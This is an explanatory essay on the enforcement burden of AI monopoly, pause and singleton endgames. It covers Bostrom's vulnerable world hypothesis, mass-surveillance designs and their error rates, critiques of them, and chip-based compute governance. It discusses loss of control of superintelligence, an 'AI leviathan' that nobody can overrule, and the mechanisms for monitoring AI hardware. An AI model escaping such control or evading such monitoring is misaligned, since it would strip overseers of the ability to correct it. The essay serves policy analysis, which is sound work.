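# How much surveillance and coercion AI monopoly, pause and singleton endgames would require

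## What is an AI endgame, and what does it cost to enforce one?

An AI endgame is a lasting arrangement for advanced AI that a strategy is meant to reach. Convergence Analysis, a research group that publishes on AI scenarios, took the word from chess. It complained that people who work on AI governance often name things to avoid, such as losing control of a powerful system, without describing the situation in which the danger would be over.

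Much of that danger comes from the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists four ways for things to go badly wrong: people lose control of the systems, malicious or careless people misuse them, great powers go to war over them, or the world gets stuck under a harmful regime. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and think extinction is a likely result of the present course. Readers who think it is far less likely may still want to know what the proposed remedies involve.

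Any AI endgame requires enforcement, because some state, company or individual will want to build what it forbids, and somebody has to stop them. An endgame's enforcement burden is the monitoring, hardware control and coercion this requires, and how long they must last. The burden is most explicit in three proposed endgames, monopoly, pause and singleton, because they put security first.

### Monopoly, pause, singleton

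In a monopoly, one state, company or joint project alone holds the most capable AI and keeps others from matching it. Barnett and Scher describe a version they call the US National Project. In it, the US government helps domestic AI companies guard their systems against theft, restricts exports, then takes charge of development itself and races for superintelligence. If the system does what its developers intend, the government gains a lead large enough to shut down rival projects, and perhaps to make other countries accept a US-led order. Barnett and Scher consider the plan reckless, but describe it because other people advocate it.

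The idea is older than AI. Shortly after Hiroshima, when only the United States could make nuclear weapons, Bertrand Russell proposed that it use its temporary lead to insist that every country except itself and its close allies disarm. Convergence Analysis quotes his estimate that this might require one or two wars, which would be brief. Albert Einstein expected the same policy to require a ground invasion of Europe and Asia, followed by generations of policing the Soviet Union. Their estimates of how much enforcement the policy would need differed by something like an order of magnitude.

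In a pause, governments forbid AI development beyond a set limit worldwide, either permanently or for a long time. Systems below the limit would stay legal. In the version Barnett and Scher favour, states first build an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI work on demand. Later, if they see the need, they use it to impose a Halt, which lasts until researchers have justified confidence that work can resume safely. That might take decades. MIRI's *Summary* of the report suggests that it could begin, for example, with a short pause after an AI disaster that governments read as a warning shot, during which they would first deal with the immediate danger.

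The singleton is the most abstract of the three. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify. So would a superintelligent machine that hardly anybody notices from day to day, because it enforces only a few background conditions, such as a ban on certain weapons, and leaves people to run their own affairs. Even a moral code could qualify, if everyone followed it and it favoured those who did. A singleton therefore need not be a tyranny, or even a government. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one.

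These categories overlap. A monopolist that has to suppress every rival project on Earth needs reach into every country, and once nobody can threaten its supremacy, it meets Bostrom's definition of a singleton. He names a decisive technological lead as one way a singleton could come about. A pause can also turn into a monopoly. Barnett and Scher mention that development might resume after a Halt in a single collaborative project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. If everyone outside the project remained under the ban, that would be a monopoly with many owners. Convergence Analysis describes an "AI leviathan", an AI system or AI-assisted agency with the power to stop anyone else from developing advanced AI. It would impose a pause on everyone else, hold a monopoly itself, and, if it worked well enough, be a singleton. A proposal's enforcement burden therefore has to be judged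 from its design, since its label reveals little.

### Security, and the freedom to choose again

Convergence Analysis judges endgames by two standards, and they pull against each other.

One is existential security, a condition in which the risk of permanent, civilization-wide catastrophe is low and stays low. The phrase comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). The forum post *what is existential security* works through Ord's argument and shows why keeping the risk low matters as much as getting it low. If humanity holds the risk at 1% per century, it has 100 centuries left on average, about 5% of the time humans have existed so far. If it instead cuts the risk by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on, its chance of never suffering such a catastrophe is just over 90%. A constant risk is acceptable only if it is minute, such as the post's example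 of one in 100 trillion per year, which adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

Convergence Analysis sets a weaker requirement, an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. The low end of that range is not very safe. If the yearly risk is constant and the expected time to failure is 500 years, the chance of failure within the first century is about 18%. Two people who both call for "existential security" can therefore be asking for very different amounts of enforcement.

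The other standard is optionality, the ability of later people to choose a different future from the one being set up now. A secure world could still be dull, unjust or worse, so Convergence Analysis wants an endgame to leave room for what some philosophers call a long reflection, a period in which humanity works out what it wants before committing itself.

The two conflict because whatever protects an arrangement from its enemies also tends to make it hard to change later. If the leviathan's builders make a mistake and nobody can overrule the leviathan, the mistake stays. The economist Samuel Hammond has argued for a bounded leviathan that humans can still control. But Convergence Analysis points out that such control is a weak point, since a malicious or foolish group could seize the controls and end the protection. A singleton also removes some ordinary remedies for bad government, because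 it has no neighbours. Bostrom observes that when one state goes wrong, its people can emigrate, its competitors can overtake it, and reformers can use better-run neighbours as a model.

A pause looks better on this count because people can lift it later, and Convergence Analysis credits it with keeping options open for that reason. That holds only if the people enforcing the pause lift it when they should. Barnett and Scher favour a Halt, but they rate its risk of a bad lock-in as middling and the US National Project's as high.

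### Lock-in of what?

Lock-in is a state in which nobody can change the world's main features for a very long time, or ever, though its exact definition is disputed. Ord defines it as key aspects of civilization being almost impossible to change. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines it by uncertainty instead. A feature is locked in at some time if its long-run outcome was notably open before then and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. William MacAskill defends a similar view in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks a ruler who could give up some control at any moment, but never will, is a central case of lock-in that a definition should include. A definition that requires change to be impossible would exclude it.

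If lock-in is defined by uncertainty, human extinction is also a lock-in. This matters for a fair comparison because a world with no enforcer can still become permanently locked in.

What gets locked in also matters a great deal. One possibility is a ruler. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, had been able to upload his mind to a computer or train an AI to imitate him closely, and had then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Death and disloyalty, which limit ordinary dictators, would no longer have limited him.

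A set of values can persist without any such person. If people can choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps of their own children, then the moral views of one period could pass unchanged to every later one. MacAskill points out that a regime whose citizens are all created or born loyal doesn't need to watch them. Lock-in of values could therefore need almost no enforcement once it is complete, so the amount of surveillance in a society is a poor measure of how locked in its values are.

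The usual mechanism for enforcing rules, such as a constitution, a treaty or a ban, is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. In MacAskill's version, a dominant power trains an AGI to understand the text of the rules and to aim to enforce it. It designs its military and police robots to obey the text and to defer to the AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI in many places and periodically reloads the original to check whether the working systems have drifted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say an AGI-backed institution could preserve, among other things, a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. They think some permanence of this sort may be good, or even necessary to keep worse things from becoming permanent. They also suggest a compromise between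 security and keeping options open, in which the institution resists every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

A permanent ban on one weapon is very different from a permanent dictatorship like Stalin's, because it leaves nearly everything else open. But a permanent ban needs a permanent enforcer, and whoever directs that enforcer already has much of what they would need to rule permanently.

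### Five questions about enforcement

Five questions bring out the enforcement burden of any endgame.

1. Who or what does the enforcer watch? It could be chip factories, data centres, researchers, or everyone. A regime that inspects a building and one that reads private messages may both go by the name of monitoring.

2. Which hardware does it control? Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI, supplied mostly by specialized chips. A training run is the long calculation that turns data into a working model by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, and its size is its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Barnett and Scher note that training the most advanced models takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes hardware an obvious place to start.

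3. Who holds the force, and against whom? A regulator that fines a company in its own country needs very little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another MIRI researcher, wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting conflict between nations. That needs an air force and a readiness to use it on a foreign state.

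4. How many violations can the arrangement tolerate? Some rules do their job while people break them all the time, and others fail completely at the first breach.

5. How long must it last? Ten years of inspections and a thousand years of inspections are different institutions. Short terms can also grow. MacAskill describes a world government that can count on only ten years in power, uses them to secure another twenty, and uses those to secure forty.

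### Speeding, and a weapon that nobody may use once

The answers to most of the other questions depend on the fourth, as speed limits illustrate. According to the British government's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, 43% of car drivers exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads in free-flowing traffic in 2024, and 44% did so on motorways. The limit is still useful because it can keep speeds down without making every driver comply, and one more speeding car does limited harm. The police can therefore monitor a few stretches of road and fine drivers afterwards, without restricting what car engines can do.

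Suppose that a million people know how to make a weapon that must never be used, and that an average of one of them tries each year. (These numbers are invented.) A police force that stopped 99% of attempts, which would be exceptional for traffic enforcement, would have only about a 37% chance of stopping them all over a century. The longer the ban has to last, the smaller the share of attempts the police can miss. For a 90% chance of stopping every attempt, they could miss no more than about one in 950 over a century, or about one in 9,500 over a thousand years.

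Fining a plotter afterwards would be useless, so the police must act before the crime, on suspicion, and they must watch all million people rather than a sample. If their methods wrongly flag one innocent person in a thousand each year, they will have to deal with about a thousand innocent suspects for every real plotter. They must also extend this policing across borders. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom's 2019 paper on technologies that could devastate civilization unless policing and global governance became far stronger, draws the same contrast between slowly accumulating emissions and a biological weapon that could kill billions in a single use. It is tolerable if a few polluters evade the rules, but with such a weapon it would be unacceptable for even one state to leave its citizens unwatched, whatever privacy rights its constitution guarantees.

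Violations of the same legal limit on AI training could range from minor to catastrophic. A laboratory that trains a model slightly over the limit may do no more harm than a car going slightly over the speed limit, but a laboratory that reaches superintelligence and loses control of it would cause a catastrophe with a single violation. Nobody yet knows how large a training run has to be to become that dangerous. An enforcer that wants to be safe will therefore set the limit low and treat small breaches as serious, which means watching many more people and machines than the dangerous cases alone would require.

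## Why would a vulnerable world need so much policing?

The best-known argument for watching everyone comes from Bostrom's 2019 paper, which is about technology in general and only in small part about AI. He asks what would happen if somebody discovered a cheap and easy way to cause mass destruction, and what a society would have to do to survive.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, either invariably or by default. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than special care. People keep drawing balls and can't put any back, because they can't un-invent a technology.

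### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example is a world where physics is different and anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In reality, after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, research showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. Partly for that reason, only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one.

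In this version of history, Szilard can't keep the secret for long. To persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he has to tell them why, which spreads the idea. Suppose he and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt, and the US government bans nuclear physics outside its own secure laboratories. Universities close their physics departments, and the students they expel speculate about the reason until some of them work it out. Scientists abroad discover the secret independently. The government then tries to remove the materials, but it can't remove all the metal from a country, and pieces of glass remain for years.

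Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and curious people blow up cities. People eventually abandon the cities and give up glass and electricity, while the authorities pay informers, raid homes and perhaps execute people on the spot for owning banned items. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble one.

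The energy in a bomb is relatively cheap. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost around $50,000 as wholesale electricity. Nobody knows an easy way to release that much energy at once, and in 1933 nobody could have known how hard it would turn out to be.

### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom hypothesizes that if people keep developing technology, they will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

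Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts for more than a decade. Fifteen percent of the population is about 1.2 billion people today, and is more than double the share killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. World GDP fell by 15% or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom sets the bar below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic policing. He presumes that even people who deeply distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

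Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three relevant features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, which means stopping forbidden acts before they happen. They can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Murders still happen, for example, though every well-run state tries to prevent them. Second, the capacity for global governance is limited, so nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act for money, power or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would help destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

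He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it's false. Even if it's true, civilization isn't necessarily doomed, because people might leave the semi-anarchic condition in time or find a defence that ends the period of danger.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Different black balls would do their damage in different ways, and Bostrom sorts them by who would cause the devastation and why.

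| Type | What makes devastation likely | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Easy nukes |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors, usually states, have an incentive to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the attacker expects to survive |
| Type-2b | A great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide |
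| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and well-meaning people set it off by accident | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter |

Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on both how easy it makes mass destruction and how great that destruction would be. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, some terrorist groups would manage it, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably end within a few years. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

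A Type-2a vulnerability can lead to catastrophe even if no one involved is a fanatic. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because neither could find and destroy all the other's missile submarines. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. The side that struck first would then have annihilated the other and come through relatively unharmed. Two governments that both wanted peace could still have gone to war, because each would have feared that the other might strike first out of fear.

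Accidents are harder to classify than they look. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it wouldn't. In 1954 American scientists calculated that their Castle Bravo test would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium. Humanity was lucky that the 1942 calculation wasn't the wrong one, because igniting the atmosphere could have killed everyone.

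But suppose the Manhattan Project's leaders had known of a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and had gone ahead because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. If the atmosphere had ignited, the disaster would have been unintentional, but Bostrom would call this case Type-2a because rivalry would have caused it. He reserves Type-0 for cases where everyone would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination.

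### Why the milder remedies fall short

Bostrom thinks giving up dangerous technology is hopeless as a general policy. He counts ideas and ways of organizing people as technologies, so stopping technological development would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere, and he regards permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in its own right. He does support restraint in narrow cases. For example, he would discourage research on laser isotope separation, which could let people enrich uranium with less energy and a smaller plant, because he thinks slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making nuclear weapons easier to build. He also favours developing defences before the weapons they protect against, which gains time but fails if attack is permanently easier than defence.

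Changing people's motives does little against Type-1 threats. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the new technology would be. It might let one person kill a million people, a hundred million, or everyone, and he treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. From a million to 8 billion is a factor of 8,000, or about 3.9 powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers offsets a doubling in how many people each can kill, which is 0.3 of a power of ten, or about 8% of that range. If the technology lets one person kill everyone, having fewer attackers helps only if none are left.

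Changing people's motives would protect against Type-2b threats only if people became far less selfish. Bostrom imagines an action that saves a person some share of their yearly income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt half the population. If moral education doubled that threshold from 1% to 2%, it would prevent only the disasters in which the saving was between 1% and 2%. Changing motives is most likely to work with states, because there are so few of them. For example, even if a state could safely strike first, nobody would worry if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

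Restricting materials works well for some technologies, but it fails when the ingredients are already everywhere or the economy needs them in too many places. Secrecy fails because other people rediscover the secret. Threats of punishment don't stop people who are willing to die. One actor's greater caution achieves little if the next is careless.

Each of these measures can help in particular cases, but Bostrom rejects them as general solutions because none would protect against every dangerous technology that might be invented. That leaves preventive policing and global governance.

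### Who has to be watched?

Preventive policing is mainly a remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities. If any of several million people could destroy a city with household materials, the authorities would have to notice preparations for an attack and intervene in time. Global governance would also be needed because some governments might refuse to watch their citizens so closely, and a plotter could work from one of those countries.

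Slow, cumulative damage, such as that from emissions, rarely calls for so much policing. The harder task is getting every government to act. Bostrom allows for exceptions. An invention that made organized crime much easier to expand, for example, might be impossible to contain without much stronger surveillance.

The case for watching individuals is weak for Type-2a vulnerabilities, because the danger comes from governments, and a government that perfectly controls its own people can still attack its neighbours. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars in history depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and persuade its population. Better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that it would make Type-2a vulnerabilities worse overall. Addressing them requires an authority that can forbid all states to use the technology destructively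 and inspect them as intrusively as necessary, perhaps while holding its own arsenal against states that cheat. Under the hypothesis, a single superpower strong enough to impose the rules on every other state would also suffice.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom imagines extreme preventive policing as a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" reviews it. The officer can talk to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or an armed response unit. People may take off the tag only in places with enough other sensors, which include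 most buildings and vehicles.

The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces unless an investigation needs them, and both software and people monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, to remind readers of the full range of uses for such a system. Encryption wouldn't protect people, since the cameras would see what they typed and what appeared on their screens. He also sketches a version in which the software sends an anonymized recording to 100 random citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them think it needs investigating.

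He writes that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP if the cost of watching one person for a year fell to about US$140, which is a condition rather than an estimate of the actual cost. For today's population of about 8.3 billion, the total would be about $1.16 trillion a year. World GDP at market exchange rates is somewhere near $120 trillion, so the share would be about 1%, and a small revision of either figure could determine whether it falls above or below that. Measured by purchasing power, which adjusts for the lower prices in poor countries, world GDP is more than $200 trillion and the share falls below 0.6%.

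Market exchange rates suit chips and cameras better, because these sell at world prices, while purchasing power suits the wages of local officers better. A world average also hides the burden on poor countries. In a country with a yearly income of $1,000 per person, $140 would be 14% of income. Richer countries would have to pay most of that, or accept gaps in coverage where a plotter might go.

Bostrom suggests that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes and cutting much of the cost of police, courts and prisons. That is possible, but it assumes that the system works as claimed and that governments would use it against ordinary crime, which goes well beyond the purpose that justified building it.

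### Eight million false alarms

A surveillance system also has to tell dangerous people from harmless ones. Suppose one person in a million is planning mass murder, or 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people. Suppose also that the system detects 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent people in a year.

The system would find 7,920 plotters and miss 80. It would also flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly a thousand for every plotter. A flagged person with no other evidence against them would therefore have a 99.9% chance of being harmless.

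Bostrom says that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The imaginary system would flag a thousand. To get down to a hundred, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000 each year. Even 0.1% a year is an optimistic error rate for software that judges everyone's behaviour all day. At 0.1% a day, there would be about 2.9 billion false alarms a year.

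A second check would reduce the number of innocent people under suspicion. If investigators looked into every case, correctly cleared 99% of the innocent people and mistakenly cleared 1% of the plotters, about 80,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion alongside 7,841 plotters, or roughly ten to one. But the number of plotters who got away would rise from 80 to about 159. These figures assume that the two checks fail independently, and a plotter who knows how to fool a camera may also know how to fool an inspector.

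The harm from those misses depends on the technology. With easy nukes, 80 missed plotters could mean 80 ruined cities. With a pathogen that kills billions after one release, one missed plotter is enough to cause a global catastrophe. The more destructive the technology, the fewer plotters the authorities can miss without disaster, and the more innocent people they will have to treat as suspects.

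### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom thinks that waiting for a black ball to appear before building such a system might be too late. A laboratory might publish a result, and within days a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. International agreement is even slower. Most people accepted throughout the Cold War that nuclear war was a real danger, yet governments achieved only limited disarmament.

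He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits this risks turnkey totalitarianism, where somebody could switch a surveillance system to total control without building anything further. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police activate only with a warrant. The police might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to get rid of and would still be there when someone panicked or someone malicious took power.

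Bostrom answers that designers could build in safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use the system, and that a careful project in calm times might forestall a worse one that a frightened government would start in a crisis. Both hopes are reasonable, but he offers little evidence for either. He concedes that the practical feasibility of such safeguards needs further study, and that even a system that worked properly might inspire imitations that lack them.

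Bostrom acknowledges other dangers. Despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion. People who believe that everything they do is recorded might become timid and conventional. If a bad ideology captured a world government, political progress might end. He says enforcement could even create a new Type-2a vulnerability, because a ruler with an AI police force and robot workers would no longer need to fear an uprising or an economic collapse, two of the things that now deter dictators from mass killing. He adds that such a ruler would usually have less reason to kill, since the police would keep him safe and the robots would make everyone rich.

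He concludes only that the hypothesis gives a pro tanto reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. He does not judge whether they do. The reason also supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns. He suggests starting with specific fields. In biology, for example, a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA as a service, so that nobody else would need their own synthesis machine.

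### Is the world vulnerable at all?

The argument so far depends on whether the urn contains a black ball, and Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, doubts that anyone can test this. The hypothesis covers all possible future technologies and their combinations, far more than anyone can explore. If somebody invented a cheap way to destroy the world, that would refute the view that the urn has no black ball, but it wouldn't prove that destruction had been nearly inevitable.

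Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds, roughly, that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as they are. He implicitly believed this for most of his life but has come to doubt it. He thinks people's opinions on it depend heavily on their training, because physicists and chemists, unlike many other people, have often seen simple rules produce startling results.

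To show how a danger might go unnoticed, Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, each grain under a thin protective layer. Fire would be unknown there. But once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, one of them could start a blaze that drew oxygen from the carbon dioxide and burned everything in its path. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, so this is only a suggestion.

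People have to decide what to do whether or not they can test the vulnerable world hypothesis, and anyone sure that the world is friendly owes an argument too. But neither point determines how much policing to accept. Bostrom says the strength of his reason for policing is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. If one reader puts that probability at 1% and another at 50%, they disagree by a factor of fifty about how much the argument should count, and no existing evidence will settle the disagreement.

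Some critics expect other inventions to provide the protection. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could defeat an engineered pathogen without surveillance, and faster progress would bring them sooner. Under Bostrom's definition, a technology is a black ball only if it makes devastation the default outcome, so a pathogen that vaccines and masks could stop would not count. This answers part of the objection, but it makes the need for surveillance follow partly from how he defines the case. A better answer is that an attacker has to release a pathogen only once, while defenders have to get a vaccine to everyone, so discovering both on the same day could still end in disaster.

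### Would the cure make it worse?

In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Brewer (2022) first assumes a best-case system, with good operators, near-perfect accuracy, democratic consent and worldwide coverage. Even then, Brewer expects people to think less freely and avoid being odd, and worries that the world would rely on a single line of defence. The essay then removes the assumptions one at a time. Bad operators could use the system to stay in power. If it were inaccurate, it would make people complacent without protecting them. If it weren't global, plotters would go elsewhere. Democratic consent seems unlikely because everyone would live with the burdens every day, while the chance of a catastrophe in any one lifetime might be small.

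Bostrom concedes many of these drawbacks. He has a good answer on consent for threats that give warning, because the public would probably demand surveillance after an attack or two. For a threat that gives no such warning, he accepts that the will to act may never appear. That is a serious gap, since the first attack could destroy civilization and leave nobody to learn from it.

Brewer also thinks that few people want to destroy the world for its own sake, and that those who do are likely to be less capable and less well connected than terrorists with political aims, with whom governments can sometimes bargain. This is a good reason to doubt that many technologies are Type-1, but it offers little reassurance about any that are, because a Type-1 technology is by definition easy enough for incompetent people to use.

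Surveillance may not have to be oppressive. Nielsen finds Bostrom's proposal repellent and suspects that there are other ways out, but he also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, and has done him little harm. He suggests research on "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He admits that he doesn't yet have a design for it. The comparison with Apple is also limited, because the High-tech Panopticon would be useless without the power to send an armed unit to somebody's house, which Apple doesn't have.

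The most damaging possibility is that surveillance creates the people it is supposed to catch. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues this in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, published in *Global Policy*, the journal that also published Bostrom's vulnerable world paper. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He proposes that totalitarian rule radicalizes a significant fraction of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want to destroy everything. Stronger policing could then produce more such people, which would call for still stronger policing.

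How much this vicious circle matters depends on how well the policing works. If it stops 99% of attempts, it would have to multiply the number of plotters by more than a hundred before more attacks succeeded than with no policing at all. If it stops only half, doubling their number cancels the benefit. The vicious circle is therefore a major worry mainly for mediocre systems, which most governments would probably build first. Ćirković's evidence is thin, since he relies on a novel and on scholars of totalitarianism rather than on measurements. He also defends Bostrom against the charge of recommending totalitarian measures outright, pointing out that Bostrom ties them to the size of the threat.

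He would prefer to identify dangerous technologies before anyone invents them. Researchers could map which technologies lead to which others, like the technology trees in computer strategy games, and steer away from the dangerous branches. A good map would let governments use narrow bans instead of general surveillance. But it would also show attackers which technologies to pursue. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can increase risk in this way, so the map would need guarding.

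### Where AI fits

Bostrom deals with superintelligence in a footnote, where he classes a race to build it as Type-2a. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to somebody willing to take greater risks. No developer wants a catastrophe, but each has a reason to accept some chance of one, like the imaginary physicists who tested a bomb that might have ignited the atmosphere. Bostrom also lists AI among the technologies that might one day give states a reason to strike first.

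If he is right, the people to watch are the few who can run such a race. Making all 8 billion people wear freedom tags would do little good, because a government with complete control of its own citizens could still race, and might be able to race harder. Policing wouldn't help at all in a Type-0 version, where all the developers cooperate but wrongly agree that a system is safe.

AI would become a Type-1 problem if an individual or a small group could use it to cause devastation. That could happen if training a dangerous system became cheap enough, or if somebody leaked a trained one that ran on ordinary computers. It could also happen if a much weaker system could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, though the black ball would then be biological.

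A catastrophe might not even require malice, because many people might try to build a superintelligence to get rich and then lose control of it. This risk doesn't fit neatly into Bostrom's typology, since it combines the large number of actors in Type-1 with the ordinary motives in Type-2a. It would be harder to police than easy nukes, which nobody would build to get rich. The authorities would have to look for ambition and carelessness, which are far more common than a wish to end the world.

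How close AI is to that point depends largely on hardware. Restricting materials fails in the easy-nukes story because glass and metal are everywhere, but it has worked fairly well for real nuclear bombs because plutonium is rare. AI is closer to the case of real bombs as long as training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialized chips.

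## How much can be enforced by watching AI chips instead of people?

If building dangerous AI requires thousands of rare chips, a government that wants to prevent it can monitor the chips and leave nearly everyone alone, because most people will never own one. It could enforce a limit on AI by tracking the chips from the factory to the data centre and checking what their owners do with them, without making anyone wear a camera.

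Researchers call this compute governance. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for checking whether anyone had used a large number of chips for a forbidden training run. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the general case for compute governance, though they credit T. Hwang with pointing out in 2018 that compute was important.

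### What makes chips governable

Developers also need data and algorithms, but these are information, which is very easy to copy. The same is true of a trained model. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make them easier to control.

A data centre with enough AI chips for a large training run can be detected because it draws a great deal of power. Suppliers can refuse to deliver chips, whereas nobody can take back a file once it has spread. Inspectors can also count the chips and work out how much computing they could do. Very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need.

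Only the largest AI projects have these properties, so Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments exempt small-scale computing. Shavit thinks enforcing rules on personal computers would mean policing how individuals use their own machines, which he considers ethically unacceptable. The privacy of ordinary people under chip monitoring depends on dangerous AI continuing to need a lot of hardware.

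Governments have taken up part of the idea. The 2023 US executive order on AI and the EU AI Act both used the size of a training run to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A newer American bill, the Chip Security Act, would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorized locations. It was still before Congress in late April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). None of these measures would let one government check how a rival government uses its own chips.

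### What each mechanism exposes

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compare eight proposals for enforcing an international agreement. They divide the work into three jobs: getting every new chip into a monitored facility, finding existing chips, and preventing forbidden use of monitored chips. They assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or diplomatic obstacles. They also leave out ordinary processors and consumer versions of the GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip that does most AI work.

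The proposed mechanisms differ greatly in how much they reveal and how soon anyone could use them. The readiness grades below come from *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that no working prototype exists.

| Mechanism | Exposes about the owner | Exposes about users | Readiness in July 2025 |
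|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Who bought how many, and where they went | Nothing | High for shipments, medium for factory inspections |
| Finding existing chips | Purchases, buildings, power use, sometimes staff | Little | High for espionage and whistleblowers |
| Location checks by the chip itself | Rough position of each chip | Nothing | Low |
| Inspecting data centres | Number, type and layout of chips | Little | High |
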